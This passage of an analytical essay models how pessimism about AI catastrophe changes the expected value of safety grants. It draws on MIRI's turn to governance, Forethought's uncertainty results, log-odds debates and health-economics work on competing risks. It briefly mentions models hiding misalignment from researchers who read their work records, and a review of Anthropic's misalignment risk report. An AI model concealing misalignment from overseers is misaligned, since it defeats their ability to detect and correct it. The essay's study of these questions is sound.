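| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10.8% | 12.0% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 10.5% | 11.7% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8.5% | 9.3% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 8.3% | 9.1% |

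Saeri and colleagues warn that the larger falls don't prove that the larger risks are more tractable. The experts may have believed they were, but they may also have known of mitigation already under way, or the larger risks may have had more room to fall. The study's design can't distinguish between these explanations. The experts also had to imagine for themselves what pragmatic efforts would include, and they weren't asked which measures would work.

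Both rules come within about two percentage points of every answer, so the survey can't be used to choose between a fixed relative reduction and the logistic model either. No starting risk was above 21.5%, and in that range the two models make nearly the same predictions. At a starting risk of 99%, halving the risk would lower it by 49.5 percentage points, while doubling the odds of avoiding catastrophe would lower it by about one percentage point. The survey is decent evidence that experts expect mitigation to gain more when the risk is moderate than when it is low, but it provides no evidence about a p(doom) of 90% or more.

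Saeri and colleagues add that a risk that looks catastrophic and impossible to mitigate may require a different approach, such as restricting how companies deploy AI or halting work on the most advanced systems. The best-known pessimists have shifted to this approach.

### Pessimism about one course of action

In 2025, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a claim about what would happen if somebody built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and it leaves open whether anybody will. MIRI has stated the claim more carefully, writing that if anyone builds such a system with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely outcome. MIRI wrote in another post that even a single project under tight international control, with all other development banned, would most likely kill everyone. On this view, the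 danger comes from building superintelligence at all, so ending the race between companies would not remove it.

A conditional estimate can be extremely high without making every grant worthless. Let q be the probability that someone builds superintelligence in the next twenty years, and d the probability that building it is fatal. Leaving aside other kinds of AI catastrophe:

p(doom) = q × d

Work that prevents or delays superintelligence lowers q, the chance that it is built. Lowering q by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by d points, where d is the chance of catastrophe if superintelligence is built. The gain is 0.99 points for a funder who puts d at 99% and 0.2 points for one who puts it at 20%, so it is about five times as large for the more pessimistic funder.

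Research that makes superintelligence safer to build has the opposite pattern. Suppose q is 90%, and a funder can pay either for research that doubles the odds of surviving superintelligence or for a campaign that doubles the odds that nobody builds it. If d is 99%, the research raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.9 percentage points and the campaign raises it by 8.1. If d is 20%, the research raises it by 8.0 points and the campaign by 1.6. Two funders who disagree only about d could therefore prefer different applicants.

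MIRI has followed this logic. It spent most of two decades on alignment research, then changed course in 2023. In its 2024 update, it said the field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough, while politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. Its first priority became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. Failing that, it wants governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from its governance researchers, compares several paths the world could take and finds the risk unacceptable on all but the one with an off switch and a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have since drafted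 a treaty that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications. MIRI told donors in its 2025 fundraiser that their gifts used to fund alignment papers and now fund governance work and the book.

Most of the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 apparently favoured policy work without sharing this pessimism. Some technical research can still be useful when d is high, because a halt only postpones the problem unless people use the time well. If ten extra years would lower d from 99% to 50%, each percentage point added to the chance of such a halt adds about half a point to the chance of survival, and much of that gain depends on research done during the halt. In its 2024 update, MIRI was likewise less hopeful than before that alignment research would succeed unless policy gave the field more time. Yudkowsky and Soares thought that humanity should first find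 ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the people made smarter.

### Is prevention any likelier to succeed?

Prevention may be nearly hopeless too. If q is 99.9%, doubling the odds that nobody builds superintelligence gains only a tenth of a percentage point. MIRI conceded in 2024 that its policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but justified them by saying that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. That is a good enough reason for an organisation already committed to this problem. But the best of several nearly hopeless plans can still be a poor use of money, so a funder who could otherwise give to a health charity needs an estimate of how much the policy work changes.

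Lisa, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the ranking. In a note attached to the update, she wrote that MIRI should keep a substantial focus on research, especially technical work that supports safety standards. She expected persuading decision-makers at AI companies to achieve more than regulation over the following one to three years.

Shulman thinks an international deal is possible, but he also finds it "extremely plausible" that one never happens. He argues that AI companies and governments can believe the danger is large and still keep going, because each adds only a little to a risk that its rivals would create anyway and gains a great deal by being ahead. The American and Chinese governments could restrain their own companies, but to hold back together, they would need to be much more convinced of the danger than if they faced no foreign competition.

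He also warns that some campaigns could make things worse. If the United States paused alone and early, its lead would shrink, and there might be less time for safety in the final stage of development. He advises judging a campaign by what happens if it fails as well as if it succeeds.

How much this matters depends on d. Suppose someone will almost certainly build superintelligence unless there is a global deal. A campaign for a unilateral pause raises the chance of a deal by one percentage point, but if no deal follows, the tighter race cuts the chance of survival by a twentieth. For a funder who puts d at 99%, the campaign is an excellent grant. It adds about one point to the chance of survival and takes away only 0.05, since there was hardly any chance of survival to lose. For a funder who puts d at 20%, it adds 0.2 points and takes away 4, so funding it would be reckless.

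More signs emerged in 2026 that a deal might be attainable. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a statement asking the American government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Its signatories included chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A report covered in July by Axios' *First look* (2026) called for a deal between all the major powers and a verified slowdown by the United States and China, to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. MIRI has since described calls for a possible slowdown from heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees.

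Asking for the means to slow down is not the same as agreeing to slow down, and the competition that Shulman describes remains. Still, modest changes in these odds matter a lot to a pessimist. A funder who puts d at 99% and raises their estimate of the chance that nobody builds superintelligence from 1% to 5% should lower p(doom) from about 98% to 94%. A campaign that doubles the odds against building it would then reduce p(doom) by about 4.5 percentage points, up from about one point under the earlier estimate.

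## What if nobody knows how hard the problem is?

Two people can give a p(doom) of 50% for this century for very different reasons. One thinks the outcome depends on what people do over the next few decades and could go either way. The other thinks making AI safe will turn out to be either easy or almost impossible, and can't tell which. Forethought compares this to campaigning for a bill before a city council. If the councillors are undecided, lobbying them could easily change the result. If they will follow a mayor who has already made up his mind, lobbying will hardly matter, even though a campaigner who doesn't know the mayor's view may still put the odds at even.

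Forethought imagines running the world forward many times from today, with differences too small for anyone to notice. Let s be the share of those runs in which humanity survives. Nobody knows s, so a funder gives each possible value a probability. The average of those values, weighted by their probabilities, is s̄, the funder's overall probability of survival. Their p(doom) is 1 − s̄.

### How uncertainty lowers the marginal effect

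In the logistic model, the marginal effect of a unit of work is α × s(1 − s). A funder who doesn't know s needs the average of s(1 − s) over all their guesses, which equals the average of s minus the average of s². The variance of s, a standard measure of spread, is the average of s² minus the square of s̄. Combining the two gives Forethought's result:

average marginal effect = α × [s̄(1 − s̄) − variance of s]

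For a given average, a wider spread of guesses about s always lowers the marginal effect. If a funder is certain that s is 50%, the variance is zero and the bracket is 0.25. If a funder thinks 1% and 99% are equally likely, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.49², or 0.2401, and the bracket is only 0.0099. Both funders have a p(doom) of 50%, but the second should expect about a twenty-fifth as much from the same grant.

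Few people hold beliefs as polarised as that. Statisticians who know almost nothing about a probability often start from the Jeffreys prior, a U-shaped distribution that puts 41% of its weight below 10% or above 90%. Even this prior only halves the marginal effect. Forethought was mainly interested in the chance that a surviving civilisation flourishes. Its best-guess distribution puts most of the weight very close to zero, and the spread cuts the marginal effect by about 60%. Forethought calls this penalty real but modest, and is surprised that it is so small for beliefs that look almost completely polarised. A 60% cut divides a grant's value by 2.5, and one grant must often beat another by that much.

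Forethought expects a smaller cut for work on survival, because people know more about it. Close calls with nuclear weapons suggest that survival isn't guaranteed, and we can easily imagine humanity surviving if technology mostly stopped advancing. Neither point helps much with AI in particular. A nuclear near miss is no evidence about whether AI systems will be easy to align, so a funder concerned with AI could reasonably apply a cut closer to the full 60%.

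The formula also assumes that α is unrelated to s. If survival is unlikely because current methods barely work on very capable systems, α is low in those worlds, and a grant for those methods achieves less there than the formula implies. But α could be high if survival is unlikely because hardly anyone has worked on the problem.

In the older model from Global Priorities Project, a problem stays unsolved until total spending reaches some unknown amount. Uncertainty about that amount can also lower the expected value of a grant in this model. If the amount lies between $1 million and $10 billion, each doubling of spending within that range has a 7.5% chance of reaching it. If people knew the amount to within a factor of ten, each doubling within the narrower range would have a 30% chance. But uncertainty raises the expected value of a grant if the funder would otherwise consider the problem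 too expensive to solve. Someone who is sure that a solution costs $100 billion, in a field that will never spend more than $1 billion, should expect a grant to achieve nothing. If they admit that it might cost a hundredth or a thousandth as much, the grant has some chance of making the difference.

### A pessimist with doubts

Consider a funder who is sure that the risk of an AI catastrophe this century is 99.9%. For them s(1 − s) is about 0.001, so grants achieve almost nothing. Now suppose they give a 10% chance to being wrong about this, and think that if they are wrong the odds are even. The average of s(1 − s) becomes:

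0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0259

If a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that the odds of catastrophe are even, the $1 million grant from earlier is worth about 26 times as much as it is to someone certain that the risk is 99.9%. It goes from a sixth as good as a health charity to about four times as good, and more than 96% of its value comes from the possibility that the odds are even. If the funder gives that possibility only a 0.4% chance, it still accounts for half of the grant's value.

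| What the funder believes | Overall p(doom) | Average of s(1 − s) | Value of a grant, compared with the first funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of a 99.9% risk | 99.9% | 0.0010 | 1 |
| 1% chance that the odds are even, otherwise a 99.9% risk | 99.4% | 0.0035 | 3.5 |
| 10% chance that the odds are even, otherwise a 99.9% risk | 94.9% | 0.0259 | 26 |
| 10% chance that the risk is only 0.1%, otherwise a 99.9% risk | 89.9% | 0.0010 | 1 |
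| Certain of a 94.9% risk | 94.9% | 0.048 | 48 |

Doubt about how hard the problem is raises a grant's expected value only if it allows for cases where the grant could help. A pessimist who suspects that AI might be perfectly safe has a lower p(doom) than one who suspects that the odds of catastrophe are even, but this doubt adds nothing to the grant's expected value, because if AI were perfectly safe, the grant would have no risk to reduce.

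A funder also can't keep an overall estimate of 99.9% and claim that doubt about the problem's difficulty makes their grants more valuable. Someone who sees a 10% chance that the risk is only 50%, and otherwise puts it at 99.9%, has an overall p(doom) of about 95%. If 99.9% already includes all their doubts, they can give at most a 0.2% chance to the risk being 50%, and the variance formula shows that their grants are worth no more than if they were certain the risk was 99.9%. It therefore helps to ask pessimists whether their number is the conclusion of one argument they find convincing, or also allows for the chance that the argument is wrong, as many well-informed people think it is.

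Yudkowsky gave a reason to distrust this kind of hope in his April 2022 post. He wrote that being badly wrong about a rocket usually means that it blows up sooner, not that it reaches its target on half the fuel. He is probably right that most surprises would be bad ones. At a risk of 99.9%, though, bad surprises can lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.1 percentage points, while a good one could raise it a great deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pessimist's model is wrong, and only one error in ten makes the odds even. That gives a 1% chance of even odds, which makes the grant 3.5 times as valuable.

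### Planning for several levels of difficulty

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) applied similar reasoning to a company's research. It said that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible, and divided that range into three scenarios:

- **Optimistic:** Existing techniques, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, are already largely enough. Misuse and social disruption are then the main dangers, and Anthropic might shift towards helping policymakers with them.
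- **Intermediate:** Catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic's main job is to find safe ways to train powerful systems and get others to adopt them.
- **Pessimistic:** Nobody can control a system much more capable than people are, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's job is to gather evidence that safety techniques don't work and to raise the alarm.

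Anthropic expected safety research to have the greatest effect in intermediate scenarios and to make little difference in pessimistic ones. The logistic model gives a similar result. If the chance of survival is 99% in the optimistic scenario, 50% in the intermediate one and 1% in the pessimistic one, and all three are equally likely, then 93% of the average marginal effect comes from the intermediate scenario. Anthropic didn't say how likely it thought each scenario was, so we can't check its plan against its own estimates. One reader also objected that the plans for different scenarios conflict. Building ever larger models to study them is fairly harmless if alignment is easy, but it could be disastrous if alignment is nearly impossible.

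More recent statements from Anthropic and its staff do not settle how hard alignment is. In November 2025, Evan Hubinger published a version of a memo he had written for colleagues, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned", but remains very worried about future ones. He uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, on which solving alignment might be as hard as inventing the steam engine, carrying out the Apollo programme, or solving P versus NP, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. Hubinger is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, but says there is little evidence against it being as hard as Apollo.

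His reason is that the hard parts haven't arrived yet. People could still check what models were doing by reading the record of their work, and the misaligned models that researchers had found were bad at hiding their misalignment. Some evidence has been encouraging. Two years earlier, he had put a 5% to 10% chance on catastrophic problems from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and by late 2025 he had lowered this to between 1% and 5%. But he had put the danger from training models to pursue long-term goals in the real world, such as running a company, at 20% to 25%. This was still his greatest concern, and developers had done too little of that training to test whether he was right.

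Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* concludes that severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed in the models it covers. This conclusion applies only to existing models, and the report lists sudden changes in capabilities or tendencies at larger scale among its limitations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less confidence in the safeguards and the alignment training. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's report. If they are right, the good record so far is weak evidence that alignment is easy, because models with limited abilities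 would have a good record even if alignment were hard. Anthropic made the same point in 2023, warning that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until somebody builds very powerful AI.

### How likely is each kind of world?

Alex Bates tried to put numbers on this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2023), an essay for a contest about AI risk. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. They estimated the probability of each of six steps that would together lead to an out-of-control AI permanently disempowering humanity. The estimates assume that somebody builds human-level AI and set no time limit. The steps came from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. They include safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and a power-seeking system taking power from almost everyone. Multiplying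 the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%.

Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. Each one took a randomly chosen respondent's answer to each of the six questions and multiplied the answers together. About half of the forecasts gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Low risks are common because a single low answer makes the product small. If one step has a 10% chance, the product can't exceed 10% even if the other steps are certain.

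The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the forecasts, but a funder calculating expected value should use their simple average. If a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%, its geometric mean is about 2%, but the overall probability of catastrophe is 25%. The simple average of Bates's forecasts is roughly 15%, which is close to the usual estimates in the field, so the essay's new information is how widely the forecasts vary.

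A simplified version of Bates's result, with three kinds of world, shows how the spread in risk affects a grant's value. Half the worlds have a 1% risk, 45% have a 25% risk and 5% have a 60% risk, so the average risk is just under 15%. The average of s(1 − s) is then 0.101. It would be 0.126 if every world had the average risk, so the uncertainty reduces the grant's value by about a fifth. The worlds with a 1% risk contribute only 5% of the 0.101, while those with a 25% risk contribute 83%. Bates may therefore be right that humanity probably lives in a low-risk world without that reducing the value of a safety grant by much.

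Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" if the answers are correlated. They probably are, since someone who thinks safe AI is hard to build may well think dangerous AI is hard to contain. Picking each answer from a different person removes these correlations, so the method produces too few forecasts in which every step is likely. It also treats disagreement among 42 volunteers as a measure of uncertainty about the world, but the volunteers could all be wrong in the same direction.

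Bates's advice to funders is more convincing than the percentages. It says they should have one strategy for a high-risk world and another for a low-risk world, rather than a single strategy for a middling risk, and should spend much more on finding out which world they are in. The earlier choice between safety research and a campaign against building superintelligence shows how much finding out could help. If superintelligence carried a 99% risk of catastrophe, the research would raise the chance of survival by 0.9 percentage points and the campaign would raise it by 8.1. At a 20% risk, the research would add 8.0 points and the campaign 1.6. Someone who considers both risks equally likely should choose the campaign, which gains 4.85 points on average against 4.45 for the research. If they could learn the true risk first, they would choose the better option in either case and gain 8.05 points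 on average, two-thirds more than from always choosing the campaign.

This is an upper limit because it assumes that the answer is reliable and arrives before the money has to be spent. If dangerous worlds look safe until very late, as Anthropic fears, a study of today's models might not provide such an answer.

### Assuming that the problem is winnable

If most of a grant's value comes from worlds where the outcome is open, its funder may be tempted to plan as if we certainly live in one. Near the end of MIRI's 2017 dialogue, Amber proposes to "condition on everything you say being false", because if Coral is right about the drones, Amber has almost no chance of success. She admits that she does this whenever victory looks unlikely enough. Coral can just about imagine someone doing it once in a lifetime, but calls doing it more than once "sheer madness", because the improbabilities quickly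 compound. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is preparing for a world that has about a one in 3,000 chance of existing.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2022, writing that desperate schemes are usually harmful because their inventors dismiss every objection by saying that everybody is doomed if the scheme doesn't work. He also thought that such schemes take people away from the less exciting work of preparing humanity to use unexpected luck.

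Weighting each world by its probability gives a different answer from assuming that the odds are even. The pessimist who thinks there is a 10% chance that the odds are even should use 0.0259 for s(1 − s). If they assume even odds, they will use 0.25 and overvalue the grant almost tenfold, judging it 40 times as good as the health charity when it is only about four times as good.

Assuming a winnable world also hides the damage a plan does if that assumption is wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI companies will cooperate. A plan would add two percentage points to the chance of survival if they did, and subtract one if they didn't, because it would use up political goodwill. Someone who assumes cooperation counts only the two-point gain. Weighted by probability, the gain is worth 0.4 points and the loss 0.8, so on average the plan lowers the chance of survival by 0.4 points.

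When the value of the future depends on several factors multiplied together, Forethought advises people working on one factor to act as if they were optimistic about the others. Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely, and a surviving civilisation has a 10% chance of flourishing in the first and a 40% chance in the second. Survival is worth four times as much in the second, so a project that adds one point to the chance of survival only there is worth twice as much as one that adds two points only in the first. This sounds like Amber's mistake but isn't, because the funder still counts both worlds at their true probabilities and gives extra weight to the one where success is worth more.

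### Log-odds as a goal

In the April 2022 post, Yudkowsky offered pessimists another way to keep going, by measuring their progress in log-odds of survival. On this scale, each doubling of the odds counts as one bit, whether the chance of survival rises from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 33% to 50%. He called this helping humanity to "die with dignity", and thought people could be proud of a project that added a bit even if everyone would almost certainly die anyway. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes the log-odds goal as given but calls the slogan depressing. It proposes an image from card games instead, where a losing player's outs are the cards that could still win.

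One reader objected that log-odds are incoherent as a final goal. A coin toss that leads to either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival is better than a fixed 0.5% chance, because its overall chance of survival is 0.55%. But its average log-odds are −5.75, lower than the −5.29 of the fixed 0.5%, so someone maximising average log-odds would choose the fixed chance, even though it makes extinction more likely. If the result of the toss were kept secret, the same person would use the overall 0.55% chance, which has log-odds of −5.20, and would prefer the coin toss. Their preference would therefore depend on when somebody looks at the coin, which shouldn't matter to a sensible preference.

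Someone who wants to maximize their average log-odds of survival would therefore sometimes pay to stay ignorant. Suppose they put their chance of survival at 0.55% because the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. Learning which figure is right would lower their log-odds on average, even though it wouldn't change the chance itself. They would turn down the kind of study that Bates wants funders to pay for.

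Yudkowsky replied that log-odds were meant as a short-term guide, and that the long-term aim is still to raise the probability of survival. He compared this with betting a fraction of a bankroll. A gambler who stakes everything on a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it raises their expected wealth by 2%, but has only a 0.12% chance of surviving ten such bets. Someone who expects more good bets later should stake a small part of their money each time. Yudkowsky thought the same applies to survival if people expect further chances to multiply the odds, don't expect chances to gain a lot of probability at once, and might eventually raise the odds far enough for the returns to diminish.

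Suppose the odds of survival are 1 to 1,000. A safe programme would double them. A risky one has a 51% chance of quadrupling them and a 49% chance of making survival impossible. If nothing else ever improves the odds, the risky programme is very slightly better, with a 0.203% chance of survival against 0.200%. But if there is a 10% chance that later work multiplies the odds by a further 1,000, the safe programme gives an overall chance of 6.8% and the risky one only 4.3%. This is because, if the later work succeeds, doubled odds become a 67% chance of survival and quadrupled odds become 80%, and that gain is too small to justify a 49% risk of having no chance at all.

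The reply is therefore sound for someone who thinks that later progress could bring humanity back to roughly even odds. The person in the example has a p(doom) of about 95% before choosing either programme, the same as the pessimist with 10% doubt. For someone who rules out such progress and puts p(doom) at 99.9%, there is no longer a case for playing safe, and log-odds are useful only as a source of motivation.

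Funders can use log-odds to compare two projects that start from the same chance of survival, since the one that adds more log-odds also adds more percentage points. They can't use log-odds to choose between safety work and a health charity, because a given gain in log-odds doesn't save a fixed number of lives. Average log-odds would also give the wrong answer when the difficulty is unknown. A project that adds 0.5 to the log-odds gets the same score whether the risk of catastrophe is 99.9% or 50%, but it adds about 190 times as many percentage points of survival when the risk is 50%. A funder who scored grants this way would have no reason to prefer work that succeeds in worlds where survival is uncertain.

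## How does danger from other sources lower the value of reducing one risk?

Preventing an AI catastrophe secures the future only if nothing else destroys it. Let a be the probability of an AI catastrophe this century. Let b be the probability that some other danger, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, causes extinction or a comparably permanent disaster in the same century. Humanity has to escape both, and if the two are independent, the chances multiply:

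s = (1 − a) × (1 − b)

If a is the risk being reduced and b is the combined risk from other, independent dangers, cutting a by one percentage point adds 1 − b points to the overall chance of survival. The gain is 0.9 points if b is 10%, but only 0.2 points if b is 80%, because in four out of five cases where the grant prevents one catastrophe, another happens anyway. The combined risk can reach 80% even if no single danger is overwhelming, for example with ten independent dangers of 15% each.

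The formula also makes risk reductions complements, so each is worth more once someone has made the other. Suppose AI and engineered pandemics each carry a 90% risk, so that the chance of surviving both is 1%. Removing one danger raises that chance to 10%, a gain of nine points, and then removing the other raises it to 100%, a gain of 90 points. If two funders each studied one danger and assumed the other would remain, they would expect a combined gain of 18 points, but removing both dangers would gain 99.

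The missing 81 points are the probability that both catastrophes would have happened. For two risks of 20%, the same difference is only four points. The difference is also tiny for small grants. Taking one point off one of the 90% risks gains 0.1 points, and taking one point off both gains 0.21. A small donor can ignore the difference, but a government or a very large foundation can't. If it could halve both 90% risks, it would gain 29 points, compared with 4.5 for halving just one.

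### Dangers with a common cause

The dangers are unlikely to be fully independent. A war between great powers, for example, could lead both to biological attacks and to the hurried use of unsafe AI. The grant's value then depends on the chance of escaping the other dangers in the particular futures where it prevents an AI catastrophe. If most of those futures have reckless governments, that chance could be well below average. Forethought makes a similar connection, expecting civilisations that survive to be more competent and so more likely to flourish. But a civilisation that survives only because of a grant is probably less competent than the average survivor.

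The table shows how much the relationship between two dangers can matter when each has a 50% chance of happening.

| How the two dangers are related | Chance of survival | Gain from removing one, percentage points | Gain from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 0% | 50 | 100 |
| They are independent | 25% | 25 | 75 |
| Both depend on how well governed the world is | 41% | 9 | 59 |
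| They always happen together | 50% | 0 | 50 |

In the third row, the world is equally likely to be well governed, with a 10% risk from each danger, or badly governed, with a 90% risk from each. Survival is more likely than with independent dangers because the two catastrophes tend to fall in the same futures. For the same reason, removing just one of them achieves little. Ensuring good governance would raise the chance of survival by 40 percentage points without completely removing either danger, so a funder who suspects a common cause should look for grants that address it. Similarly, Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, count nuclear and biological terrorism as a single catastrophe with a higher frequency if one policy would prevent both.

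Advanced AI could also change the other risks directly. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that it might design vaccines, enforce nuclear disarmament or help people settle other planets, but might also design pathogens or make nuclear escalation easier. Suppose the other dangers pose a total risk of 40% without advanced AI, but only 10% with safe advanced AI. Reducing AI risk by one percentage point through research that makes such systems safe would then add 0.9 points to the chance of survival, compared with 0.6 points for the same reduction through a campaign that stops anyone building them. Research has this advantage only to the extent that safe AI arrives before the other dangers occur.

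### What health economists have found

Health economists meet the same problem in individual lives, since a person who recovers from heart disease can still die of cancer. Murphy and Topel (2006) estimated what longer and healthier lives are worth to Americans in *The Value of Health and Longevity*. In their model, progress against one disease raises the value of progress against the others, because a lower death rate at one age adds more years of life if people are likely to survive the following ages. American men gained about seven years of life expectancy between 1970 and 2000, and women about five. Murphy and Topel calculate that the fall in mortality since 1970 made further health progress about 18% more valuable. The effect is modest for such a large improvement, probably because most Americans in 1970 already had decades left to live.

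When one danger recedes, people may also do more to protect themselves against others. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, argue that judging a vaccination or screening programme only by its target disease may greatly underestimate its effect. *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, an earlier paper by Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997), explains that people have little reason to guard against one cause of death when another is likely to kill them first, so removing the nearer threat makes it worthwhile to guard against the others. In data from the United Nations' Expanded Program on Immunization, Dow and colleagues found evidence of such spillovers between biologically unrelated causes of death.

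Reducing the risk from AI probably wouldn't lead governments to spend more on preventing pandemics, since few of them limit that spending because they expect AI to kill everyone first. Donors and researchers who choose whichever danger they consider most pressing are more likely to shift to other risks.

Other research concerns how much people will pay for their own safety. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, find that, under reasonable assumptions, a person at risk of dying from other causes will pay less to reduce a given risk. The effect is negligible when the other risks are small, so ignoring them rarely causes much error in ordinary policy, but it can be substantial when they are large. *The effect of health status on willingness to pay* reports a similar pattern in a survey of a large sample of the general population. People wanted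 a programme against an illness more if they thought they were at high risk of that illness, and less if they thought they were at high risk of other illnesses.

### Money is worth less to the dead

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, describe an opposite effect, in which other dangers can raise the amount a person should pay to reduce one risk. In Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun, removing one bullet adds one sixth to the player's chance of survival, whether it is the only bullet or one of four. A rational player should usually pay more to remove one of four, because there is still an even chance that he will be "dead anyway" and have little use for the money. Many people would instead pay more to remove the only bullet. If the player has no heirs and values every dollar he lives to spend equally, he should give up a third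 of his wealth to go from four bullets to three, but only a sixth to go from one to none.

This does not contradict Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, because the bullets are all part of one danger. Danger from elsewhere reduces both the benefit of safety and the value of the money spent on it. For someone with no use for money after death, both fall by the same proportion, so background risk doesn't change the price they would pay. For someone with heirs, the benefit falls by a larger proportion, so they would pay less. If a dollar left to heirs matters half as much as a dollar spent while alive, a 5% background risk lowers the price by less than 3%, but an 80% risk lowers it by two-thirds.

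The "dead-anyway" effect can also reverse. Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, consider a parent who can't buy life insurance and whose family depends on the parent's future earnings. Money may then matter more if the parent dies, so a higher risk of death makes the parent less willing to spend it on safety. Breyer and Felder describe the evidence on the dead-anyway effect as inconclusive. Gerking, Adamowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Baseline risk and marginal willingness to pay for health risk reduction*, found the opposite of the effect: parents would pay less for a given cut in heart-disease risk if the risk was higher to begin with. However, their study concerned illness, not death.

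How much a funder gives up by paying for safety work depends on what the money would otherwise do. If the foundation would keep it for projects fifty years from now, a high chance of catastrophe makes those projects less valuable too, so the funder gives up little by spending it now. If the money would go to a health charity next month, it would do most of its good before any catastrophe, so the funder gives up nearly as much as someone who expects humanity to survive. Pratt and Zeckhauser also warn governments against acting like a person who expects to die and will spend almost anything on a small chance of rescue. A government spends everyone's money, including that of many people who will live to need it.

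### Catastrophes that people survive

When catastrophes make people poorer without killing everyone, background risk raises the value of preventing one of them. Martin and Pindyck illustrate this with two disasters, each certain to halve consumption at some future date unless society prevents it. Society would give up to 33% of its consumption, now and at that date, to prevent one disaster if it were the only threat, and up to 40% if the other were coming too. This is because losing half of what they have hurts people more when another disaster has already made them poorer. The result holds if people are fairly averse to risk, as most estimates in economics suggest.

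Society would pay 60% of its consumption to prevent both disasters, which is less than twice the 40% it would pay to prevent either one alone. If preventing each one costs 35%, society should prevent one and endure the other, even though preventing either one alone would be worth the cost. Martin and Pindyck then apply the method to rough figures for seven threats, including a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism and a climate catastrophe. The amounts society would pay to avert each threat alone add up to 46% of consumption, but it would pay only 34% to avert all seven. At a moderate level of risk aversion, the best policy prevents every threat except earthquakes and the climate catastrophe. At a higher level, it prevents the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

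That part of the analysis matters little to someone making a $1 million grant, because the complications arise only when prevention takes a noticeable share of a society's income. Which dangers are included in b matters more to a funder. A recession or a war that humanity recovers from may make the future somewhat worse, but it doesn't cancel the benefit of preventing extinction. The expert survey of 24 AI risks counted any event with more than a million deaths as catastrophic, so adding up its probabilities would greatly exaggerate the background risk.

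Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, extend the model to pandemics that kill part of the population. They estimate that society should be willing to pay more than 10% of consumption to prevent such pandemics, in good part because of the separate threat of economic disasters. But their method converts each death into an equivalent loss of consumption, so deadly disasters would be expected to behave like disasters that reduce consumption. It gives no reason to expect the same of extinction, which leaves nobody for a second disaster to harm.

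### How much background risk does AI safety work face?

Background risk covers only the dangers a grant does not address, so a 95% p(doom) from misaligned AI should not be counted as background risk for a grant that works on misaligned AI. If the grant lowers that risk by one percentage point, the chance of survival rises by one point, less a reduction for the other dangers. A funder who multiplies that point by the remaining 5% chance of survival counts the same danger twice. The high estimate may still be a reason to expect the grant to lower the risk by less, which is the argument from the logistic curve.

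Dangers other than AI probably lower the value of reducing AI risk only a little. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts humanity's expected lifespan at a few hundred thousand years or more if it faced only natural dangers. Nuclear and biological weapons might shorten that by a factor of ten or a hundred. Even an expected lifespan of a few thousand years means a risk of only a few percent per century. Growiec and Prettner think that AI without guarantees of safety would probably reduce the expected lifespan to decades.

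On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average estimate of the risk of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with about three percentage points of that from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for the same period was one in six, with about ten points from AI. If the risks are independent, the other dangers total about 2% on the first estimate and 7% on the second, so cutting AI risk by one point still raises the chance of survival by at least 0.93 points. The Metaculus figure may be too low, since forecasters who predict survival aren't penalized if everybody dies. But the other dangers would have to total 50% to halve a grant's value, which is far above either estimate.

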